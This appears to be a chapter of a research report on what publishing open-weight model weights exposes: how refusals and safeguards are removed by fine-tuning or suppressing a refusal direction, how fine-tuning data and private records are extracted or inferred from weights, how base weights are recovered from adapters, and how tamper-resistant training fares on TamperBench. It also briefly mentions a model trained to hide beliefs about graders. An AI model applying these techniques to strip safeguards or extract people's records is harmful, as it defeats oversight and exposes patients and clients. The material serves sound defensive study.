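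*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the analysis, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models that had their safeguards in place. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, which is far more than the 2023 experiments cost but still affordable for one person. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that modified versions are already circulating.

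Zhipu could have trained GLM-5.3 to resist manipulative prompts better, but that would not have protected the published weights. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the earlier GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against such prompts than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But it added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are.

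Anthropic has a commercial interest in such findings, but its report acknowledges that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected more directly that by 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (reported in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because a month is a short time and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer. There is much stronger evidence that the safeguards are easy to remove than that removing them has led to harm.

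### House rules, disclaimers, persona and usage limits

Most of this evidence concerns refusals of harmful requests. A company may care more about other behaviours, such as its model never recommending shares, always telling patients to see a doctor or staying friendly. The evidence applies to some of these behaviours better than to others.

A company's rule that its model must decline a subject produces a kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to give professional advice and to answer incomplete questions, in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The directions differed. When the researchers suppressed the one for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests in four categories unrelated to safety. Suppressing a single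 direction derived from all 11 kinds reversed between 69.5 and 87.1 per cent of refusals. A company's rule might therefore partly survive an attack aimed at safety refusals, but would probably not survive one aimed at refusals in general. The researchers did not test any company's own rules.

Companies often put their own rules in the system prompt instead of training the model to follow them, but whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to include that prompt. After Arditi and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B, the model complied with 22.6 per cent of harmful requests when they kept Meta's default system prompt and 79.9 per cent when they left it out.

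An answer with a disclaimer is not a refusal, so the figures above do not apply to it directly. The disclaimer may also come at the end, where the finding about opening words is of little help. Joad and colleagues found internal features specific to legal disclaimers, which suggests that someone could adjust these separately. They did not measure how much training it takes to remove a disclaimer, or whether disclaimers disappear along with refusals.

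**Persona.** In 2023, training on ten examples was enough to give both models a new identity. But removing a model's refusals may leave its persona intact. Preliminary experiments by Arditi and colleagues suggested this, and a counterterrorism researcher told NPR that some modified models had a "bubbly persona" and praised the idea of building a bomb. This could be worse for a company than losing the persona, because the altered copy would still sound like its product.

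The server enforces usage limits, such as how many requests a customer can make or which plan they need, so the weights don't contain these limits. The weights also don't contain account bans or the automated request screening that Anthropic uses on its closed models, which *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes.

It is less certain that a new holder could keep a specialist skill while removing the rest of the fine-tuned behaviour. Arditi and colleagues tested general abilities, which come mostly from the base model, but not a skill that a company had added in the same fine-tuning as its house rules. If one small adapter holds both the skill and the rules, removing the rules might damage the skill more than general abilities such as school mathematics. A company can find out by removing a rule from its own model and running its specialist tests again.

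## What published weights reveal about the fine-tuning and its data

Someone who has a model's weights can also use them to find out how the company trained it. The model can often reproduce examples from its training, or close variants of them, even though the weights don't contain those examples as readable text. Anyone with the base model as well can compare the two models to see what the fine-tuning changed.

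Publishing the weights puts two kinds of secret at risk. The recipe is the tasks, example answers and mix of subjects that gave the model its skills. Records are facts about particular people that happened to be in the training data, such as a patient's name or a client's debts. A rival can use an approximate copy of the recipe, because a mathematics problem with slightly different numbers is just as useful for training, whereas a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless. Researchers therefore measure the two kinds of leakage differently, and a company needs different precautions against each.

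### Extracting alignment data

In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues recovered fine-tuning data from models that anyone can download. Their method requires control of the chat template, the text that a hosted service puts around the customer's message. Someone who runs the model can supply only the template's opening, without a message, and the model will continue by writing a user's message, often with an answer.

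Developers usually introduce the template's special tokens during fine-tuning, so the researchers expected the model to associate them with the fine-tuning data. They compared 1,000 outputs that began with the template's opening to 1,000 that did not. The average similarity to the nearest training example, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, was 0.892 with the opening and 0.857 without it.

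The chat template brings out memorised text in only some tests. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) describes the more usual test, in which researchers give the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it completes the passage. The model did so much less often when a chat template was added, because the marker for its reply then separated the beginning of the passage from the rest.

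For their main experiment, Barbero and colleagues used OLMo 2 13B, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published all its training data. They generated a million outputs and compared each with the 939,000 examples used in the first stage of fine-tuning. To measure similarity, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They counted an output as memorised if its similarity to a training example was at least 0.95, a threshold they chose after reading samples at different similarity levels.

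Earlier studies mostly compared texts character by character. By that method, with the usual threshold of 0.9, the model seemed to have leaked almost nothing. But one output repeated an arithmetic question from the training data with the same correct answer and nearly the same working, but four different wrong options. The two texts scored 0.986 by meaning but only 0.699 by characters, which is below the threshold. The researchers conservatively estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of what can be extracted.

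A high score does not always prove copying, since two people can write almost the same question about a common exercise. The model reproduced some examples far more closely than others. It was more likely to reproduce those that had similar texts in earlier training or several versions in the fine-tuning data.

### Training a new model on the extracted data

To test whether the outputs were useful, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 7B twice, once on the original data and once on about 930,000 extracted examples filtered with Google's Gemini 2.5.

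| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.738 | 0.785 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.208 | 0.171 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.612 | 0.605 |
| Instruction following | 0.662 | 0.503 |

On the four other tests, training on the extracted data produced scores about as good as training on the original data, or slightly better. The researchers suspect that the extracted data contained too few examples that teach a model to follow instructions precisely. It was also smaller, at about 850 million tokens compared with 1.3 billion.

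These scores don't measure how much of the original data the model reproduced, because training on a model's outputs can work even when they aren't copies of that data. But a rival that distils a model through a hosted service has to supply the questions, and here the model generated the questions as well. A rival could therefore skip much of the work of designing a training set.

Barbero and colleagues then tested reinforcement learning. They expected less memorisation because this training rewards good answers and does not directly teach the model to repeat the questions. But when they took 100,000 outputs from Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a model trained this way on public mathematics problems, they found some of the training questions word for word. The probability of some questions had risen about a millionfold, from 10⁻¹¹ in the base model to 10⁻⁵, and the researchers could not explain how.

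They also repeated the retraining test with a Qwen2.5 model that has 7 billion weights. They trained it on 57,000 problems, extracted 57,000 usable problems from it, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the extracted problems. The two models performed similarly on four mathematics benchmarks.

A company like Harvey cannot assume that reinforcement learning keeps its training tasks secret. Harvey's checklists may be safer, because only the grading model needs to read them, but Barbero and colleagues did not test anything similar.

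The researchers could check their results only because OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero have public training data. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, whose fine-tuning data is private, also produced texts that looked like training examples, but nobody outside its developer can confirm that they were. How much a typical commercial model would leak remains uncertain. The method doesn't work directly on closed models because their operators control the template. A customer would have to imitate the effect of the special tokens, which the researchers think may be possible but did not try.

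### Comparing the model with its public base

Someone who has both the published weights and the base model can learn the purpose of the fine-tuning without extracting any training examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. Twenty were trained on false facts, such as invented rules for baking cakes. Others were trained to give bad medical or financial advice, conceal a secret word or express a fondness for cats.

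The researchers ran each model and its unmodified counterpart on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. For the first five tokens of each text, they took the activations h (each token's list of numbers) at a middle layer. They then calculated the average difference at each position:

δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

δ revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the web text was unrelated to it. When the researchers translated δ into words, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to that subject. When they added an enlarged δ to the model's activations, its answers resembled the fine-tuning data. One model, asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, gave a method for baking a cake.

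GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained to do. With these results and five questions to both models, it identified the general purpose in 91 per cent of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. It got most of the details right in 30 per cent of cases with the results and 1 per cent without them.

The traces were strong because the training was narrow. More realistic training for a specialist field left weaker traces that were still partly readable, and broad training for chat left little or no trace. A model trained for a single legal task probably reveals more about its training than a general assistant does.

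A company can partly hide the traces by mixing unrelated text into the training data. When the researchers added as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data, GPT-5 could no longer reliably name the subject. But the models also learned the intended facts less well, and in one of the three models tested the loss was considerable.

A later method overcomes much of this protection. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that the two models gave to every possible next token, again on unrelated text, and listed the tokens whose scores had most often risen sharply. This revealed more than the earlier method at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data. The researchers also tested the method on a Llama model with 70 billion weights that had been taught 52 false beliefs about what automatic graders reward and then trained to conceal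 them. One pass found words related to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" pointed to a belief that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate.

A rival has to interpret the clues these methods give. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe in plain language how fine-tuning changed it. The descriptions were accurate in two proof-of-concept tests, one on hidden behaviours and one on newly learned knowledge.

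### Finding substitute training data

Once a rival knows the subject, it still needs something to train on. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used the two sets of weights to pick suitable texts from public sources. If g(x) is the change that one training step on text x would make to the base weights, they looked for a set of texts that makes the sum of

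g(x) · (W − W₀)

as large as possible. In other words, training on these texts should push the base model towards the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model supplied the labels for the texts.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, a small older model, on 10,000 examples of a classification task. They then selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on them. The table shows how often the resulting models classified texts correctly.

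| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The selection worked well for news and much less well for the other tasks. In another test, a Llama model with 3 billion weights learned to predict web documents. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was 3.3 after training on random texts, 2.3 after training on selected ones and 2.0 after training on the original data.

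The selected texts were hardly more similar to the original data than random texts, so this method mainly finds substitutes for that data. It can also help locate the original data if it is public. When the researchers put some of the original examples among the candidates, the results improved as the share of those examples grew. If a company assembled its training set from public sources, a rival could probably find at least part of it.

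### Recovering a private base model

A company might try to prevent such comparisons by keeping its base model private. For instance, it could train a public model further on confidential material, use the result as its base, and publish only specialised versions of it. This may fail if the company makes those versions with adapters.

Suppose it merges a different adapter into the same private matrix W₀ each time:

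W₁ = W₀ + D₁, W₂ = W₀ + D₂, W₃ = W₀ + D₃ …

Someone with two versions built on the same base, W₀, can calculate W₁ − W₂ = D₁ − D₂. The base cancels out, but the difference can be divided between the two adapters, D₁ and D₂, in many ways. Each further version narrows the possibilities, because the same W₀ has to fit all of them and each D must have the simple form of an adapter.

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that a model's base weights can be recovered from a handful of its fine-tuned versions. They recovered the base weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion almost exactly from five versions that people had shared online. For the language model Mistral 7B, they used 12 versions fine-tuned on example conversations, or eight fine-tuned on preferences. The calculation needs no training data and takes less than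 five minutes for Mistral 7B on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

If the adapters contain the refusals, the recovered base model lacks them. If the private base contains confidential material, whoever recovers it can search for that material. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, but their method requires several merged adapters built on the same base, so a company that publishes only one version avoids it. The method also does not cover versions in which the company retrained all the weights, which they consider probably the hardest case.

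### When the training data contains client records

Unlike a leaked training recipe, which harms the company, a leaked record harms someone who had no part in the decision to publish the weights. Barbero and colleagues found that training examples with many near-copies were the easiest to extract, but records can leak for a different reason. A model can memorise a unique detail because nothing else in the data helps to predict it.

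In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with invented job applications. They trained models on 2,000 examples, of which 20 asked for an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application. The models memorised these 20 numbers almost perfectly, while their average performance on unseen data looked good. They also memorised more when datasets were small, learning rates (the size of the adjustments to the weights at each step) were high, or training ran too long. Stopping training at the point of best performance on unseen data reduced memorisation, but least for rare details like the favourite numbers.

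These researchers mostly measured whether a model's probabilities revealed which records it had been trained on. Getting a model to write out an unknown record is harder. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tried this with 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich university hospital. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights to write follow-up plans, a task for which patients' names are irrelevant. They then gave it the text just before a name in the original document.

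The model's most likely continuation was the right name in only one case, the same as before fine-tuning. When the researchers also supplied the name's first letter, fine-tuning raised the number of correct completions from 25 to 91, but these covered 15 different names both before and after. This leak is fairly small, given that the attacker already had most of the document, but it may still be unacceptable to a hospital.

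Such tests can underestimate what someone with the weights could recover, because further training can make a model reproduce text that it normally would not. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced no passage longer than 26 words from 81 books. After further training on novels by Murakami, models reproduced long passages by other authors. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) describes a similar effect for personal data after training on unrelated facts.

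As *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) points out, the text recovered through such fine-tuning comes from the model's earlier training. When someone downloads a company's model and fine-tunes it, that earlier training includes the company's own fine-tuning. A company that tests its model for leaks should therefore also test copies it has trained further.

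### Precautions and what they cost

**Removing duplicates** is the easiest precaution. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) summarises several studies in which removing them reduced memorisation without making the model worse, and in one case improved it. Near-duplicates matter too. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that memorised passages shared far more phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data than other passages did.

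But removing duplicates does little to protect a detail that occurs only once. The number of times a name appeared in the hospital data explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often the model produced it.

**Differential privacy** limits how much any single record can influence the finished model. During training, the program caps the effect of each example and adds random noise. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. For any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes, the training procedure M must satisfy

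Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is now a very small probability by which the limit may be exceeded. The smaller ε is, the stronger the protection. At ε = 2, one record can make an outcome about seven times as likely, and at ε = 6 about 400 times, apart from δ.

This guarantee still holds after the weights are published. Retraining the model or comparing it with its base cannot weaken the guarantee, nor can any other calculation on the weights, unless it uses the private data again. However, a limit on each record gives less protection to a client who appears in many records. The guarantee also does not hide the recipe, which consists of what many examples have in common.

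The cost in quality varies widely. Szep and colleagues measured it on three tasks, each scored from 0 to 1 on its own scale.

| Training data | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With differential privacy (ε = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,306 discharge summaries | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 2,553 pathology reports | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| About 30,000 synthetic financial documents | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

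The model kept about nine-tenths of its gain from fine-tuning on the discharge summaries, but lost more than half of its gain on the much smaller set of pathology reports. The privacy benefit also varied. Over repeated runs on the discharge summaries, privacy protection reduced the number of names the model completed from a first letter by about 40 per cent. On the financial documents, the number of correct names hardly changed, from 3,601 to 3,563, but the model had already guessed 3,402 correctly before any fine-tuning.

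Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that differential privacy strict enough to prevent memorisation removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. In *DP-SelFT*, Dong (2026) proposes a way to reduce this loss but still describes the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial.

**A targeted penalty** may reduce the model's quality less. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide the data in half, train a reference model on one half, and train the model for release on the other. They penalise the second model wherever it gives a token a higher probability than the reference model does, since this suggests it is memorising a particular record. In their tests, this removed most of the memorisation with little loss of quality. But the released model learns from only half the data, the method has no formal guarantee, and they did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

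**Training the model to withhold names** worked well in some of Szep and colleagues' tests. After this training, a model with 8 billion weights completed 3 names when given a first letter, down from 48, while its task score fell from 0.74 to 0.70. This is a reasonable safeguard for a hosted model but less reliable for a published one, because the names may still be stored in the weights and anyone who has the weights can try to undo the safeguard with further training.

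**Keeping client records out of the training data** is the only one of these precautions that ensures the fine-tuning cannot leak them. Harvey did this with Tenet, but had to invent its cases. Another company could instead remove names and other identifying details from real documents, but this takes careful checking. The Munich researchers combined search patterns, a language model and manual review to find the names in their discharge summaries.

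A company that leaves out real records also loses whatever the model would have learned from them. Fine-tuning on the discharge summaries raised the score for follow-up plans from 0.52 to 0.71, and invented summaries might not have raised it as much. If the model only needs to look up facts about a client, the company can keep the records in a database and supply the relevant ones with each request. If it needs to learn from the records, the company can train on them and keep the weights private. Szep and colleagues kept the weights private for every model they had trained on patients' data.

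## Hardening and testing a model before its weights are published

Before publishing a model's weights, a company can train them to make the model's behaviour harder to change later, and it can keep dangerous material out of the training data. It can also attack its own model while it can still decide against publishing, to find out how much harm a modified copy could do.

### Training against a simulated attacker

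Ordinary safety training improves the model as it is on the day of release. Tamper-resistant training aims to improve what the model becomes after someone else has trained it further. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method for this called TAR. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats five steps:

1. The training program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, for 64 updates. This is the inner loop.
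2. It measures how dangerous the attacked copy has become.
3. It works out how to change the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage.
4. It works out which change would keep the original model good at harmless tasks.
5. It applies both changes to the original weights and starts again with another simulated attack. These repetitions are the outer loop.

If θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the program looks for the θ that minimises

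λ₁ · (average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

L_TR is high when the attacked copy is dangerous. L_retain is high when the original model has become worse at predicting ordinary text, or when its activations on that text have moved away from those of the starting model. The two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

In step 3, TAR treats the attack as a fixed addition to the weights, so the program can calculate a correction for the attacked copy and apply it directly to the original. This approximation avoids tracing the effect of every original weight through all 64 updates, which an exact calculation would require.

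L_TR worked better when it made the attacked copy's next-token predictions on dangerous text as uncertain as possible. With enough training, the resistance lasted for the whole simulated attack. When L_TR instead made the attacker's training error as large as possible, which is the obvious choice, the model resisted only the first few updates and the attacker soon recovered.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25 per cent. They then attacked the model in up to 26 ways, usually with 500 updates.

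| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | General knowledge without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

An earlier method had reduced the biosecurity score to 31.2 per cent, but the attacks brought it back to 64.9 per cent. TAR resisted the attacks much better, but it lowered the general-knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points.

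TAR did less well at protecting refusals, which are closer to what most companies want to preserve. After fine-tuning attacks, manipulative prompts succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 per cent against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. It was less reliable against attacks with adapters and against some learning rates the simulated attacker had not used.

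### Self-destructing models

TAR builds on a proposal by Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, to make harmful retraining require so much data or computing that an attacker would rather start from scratch. In a small experiment, they trained a simple language model that could still learn to recognise people's professions from text but was hard to retrain to identify their gender.

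In a later version, harmful retraining damages the model's other abilities. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe how this method, SEAM, works. Let g_h be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers, which is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and g_b the same for ordinary tasks. A small training step of size η that reduces the harmful error changes the weights by −η·g_h. The error on ordinary tasks then changes by about

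−η · (g_h · g_b)

SEAM trains the weights so that the gradients for ordinary and harmful tasks point in opposite directions. Fine-tuning that makes the model better at harmful tasks then makes it worse at ordinary ones.

The attacker ruins only one copy this way and can download the model again and try something else. Kuo and colleagues also found that defences built to withstand fine-tuning, including TAR and SEAM, can fail against simpler changes to the model.

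### What TamperBench found

Developers of tamper-resistant training often report that it withstands thousands of updates or more. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred at best. TamperBench is a common test for comparing such claims. It produced the finding from Waterloo and FAR.AI, mentioned earlier, that all 21 models could be modified.

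The researchers used nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters its internal calculations as it runs. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its general-knowledge score. Without this limit, an attack can look successful because the model agrees to every request, even if it has become too incompetent to help.

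A grading program scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were specific and convincing. Under the most effective tampering, every model scored above 0.74, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that their developers had hardened in different ways.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models with 8 billion weights. The table shows both sets of results for the defences with the clearest figures.

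| Defence | Harmfulness after malicious tampering | General-knowledge score before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| TAR, developers' weights | Worst case 0.12 lower than without the defence | 0.18, down from about 0.45 |
| CRL, developers' weights | Average unchanged at 0.85 | Unchanged at about 0.45 |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine, rebuilt | Average still 0.70 or higher | 0.07 to 0.09 on the Llama models, down from 0.38 to 0.46 |
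| Booster, rebuilt | Average within 0.04 of the undefended model, on two models | 0.14 lower on Llama-3-8B-Instruct |

The researchers' rebuilt version of TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The rebuilt CRL and two more defences, RSN-Tune and SDD, made as little difference as Booster. TAR's low general-knowledge score came mostly from wrong answers and partly from answers in the wrong format. CTRL and T-Vaccine failed to protect the Llama models and left them no better than guessing, which would have ruined a company's product.

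The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 updates and only 2 per cent harmful examples. After the researchers adjusted its settings, Booster reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on a Llama base model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Customers may accidentally do similar damage if their training data contains a few bad examples. CRL also reduced the harm from fine-tuning on harmless data, from 0.35 to 0.26. A company might use one of these defences against accidents, provided the model remains useful and customers can still adapt it.

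Most of the models tested had at most 8 billion weights, but in preliminary tests larger ones were just as easy to modify. The benchmark measures refusals, so it does not directly contradict TAR's better results on dangerous knowledge. It also does not cover house rules, disclaimers or tone. A company could use such training to protect its own rules instead of refusals, but these results give it little reason to expect the rules to survive a determined attacker.

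### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. A developer can instead remove texts on a dangerous subject from the base model's training data, so that the model learns little about it. Someone who wants the model to have that knowledge then has to teach it, which takes suitable data and more compute than removing the refusal training.

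In 2025, researchers from UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford tested removing harmful text from a model's training data. According to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, this could be more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. But filtering text on the scale of the web is expensive, and filters miss some dangerous texts and discard some useful ones.

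Removing only part of the harmful material from the training data may achieve little. OpenAI filtered harmful texts out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several sets of biology data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of about the same general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After refusals were trained out of both models, they did about equally well on biology tests.

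Thinking Machines raises two further doubts. A model that reasons well may work out what its developer left out, and dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate cleanly from ordinary technical knowledge. In cybersecurity, for example, finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the purpose is to repair it or to exploit it.

Moonshot AI's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, suggests how difficult it is to harden a model before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. K3 had scored only 33 per cent, so the removal prevented about a sixth of what would have been a 57.5-point increase.

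In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) concludes from the model's description that it has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot could avoid training the model further in hacking but could not remove the hacking knowledge already in the base model. Training in programming and other long tasks may also have made the model better at hacking.

Government tests also suggest a large increase, though they used different tasks. In tests by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 failed in all 41 attempts to write an attack that takes over a target program, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 on average. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, in simulated attacks on three computer networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). No open-weight model had reached that level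 before.

Even perfect filtering of the training data could only keep a skill out of the model, by leaving nothing in the weights for an attacker to bring out. It would not protect behaviours the company trained in, such as refusals, disclaimers or a friendly tone, because someone else can train them out again.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model also cannot filter the data the base model was already trained on. If it wants a model that knows little about making nerve agents, it can look for a base model whose developer removed that material, and avoid adding any in its own fine-tuning. Filtering will not help a company that wants its model to always tell patients to see a doctor.

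### Worst-case fine-tuning: OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Safeguards may not survive publication, so a company needs to know what its model could do without them. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues instead retrained the larger of its two versions to make it as dangerous as they could.

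The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and more than a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. First they used reinforcement learning to reward answers that complied with unsafe requests. After they adjusted some settings, the model refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, using specialist tasks and a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using 264 exercises of the kind set in hacking competitions.

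The test used two comparisons. The first was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" risk level in its own safety framework. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second comparison was with three open-weight models that anyone could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). It was meant to show the marginal risk, which is what a new release adds to the risk from models that are already public.

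**Biology.** The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, but often by a small margin. On most tests, an existing open-weight model matched or came close to gpt-oss as released. The retrained model was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

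Retraining made little difference to the model's performance on cybersecurity tasks. The original model had not refused any of them, so removing refusals did not help. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as poor time management. No version scored higher than o3. None of the models succeeded in simulated networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance what was possible. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In making that decision, OpenAI also considered possible threats and the available safeguards.

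The test could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI did not retrain the other open-weight models or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But it used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a well-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

OpenAI's rule for deciding whether to release the model is harder to check than the model's scores. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine. METR also asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that the retrained model usually scored below o3, but not which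 scores would have stopped the release. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication.

A smaller company that has fine-tuned a public base model can use the same approach at lower cost, by retraining both its own version and the base in the same way and comparing them. Its release adds dangerous capability only if its own version is more capable than the base after this retraining. This may be unlikely for a legal assistant such as Tenet, but a company that has taught a model chemistry or computer security should check.

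### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines also carried out a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities before it published Inkling and a smaller version in July 2026. It combined this with its own safety tests and with tests by four outside organisations:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about self-harm and eating disorders.
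- FAR.AI tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge and whether the model could use it. They also covered harmful requests in 17 languages, with text, images and sound. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

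Thinking Machines' rule was that publication should not add "material incremental risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company did not think it was enough for Inkling to be no more capable than those models, because a model can make an existing danger easier to exploit if it is simpler to customise or run, or if it accepts images and sound. After considering these factors, the company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

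This is a broader test than a comparison of scores, but it needs more judgement. OpenAI's study measured marginal risk only by test scores, and Wallace and colleagues list this among its limitations.

### Whether small increases add up

Comparing a model only with those already public has an obvious weakness. Suppose that each new release may exceed the most dangerous public model by a small amount, m. If the level today is r₀, it can reach

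r₀ + n·m

after n releases. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, while the total rises without limit.

Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Their reply is that developers should also consider absolute risk. A new model with risk r would then have to pass two tests:

r − r_public ≤ m and r ≤ C

where r_public is the highest risk among public models and C is a fixed ceiling. The small increases can then continue only until they reach C. OpenAI's comparison with o3 and the "High" level served as such a ceiling.

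This answers the objection in principle, but only if developers keep the ceiling fixed and outsiders can check that they do. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's ceiling because its thresholds are unpublished. One company's ceiling also doesn't bind the others. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that no common standard exists, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The least cautious developer can then raise r_public for everyone.

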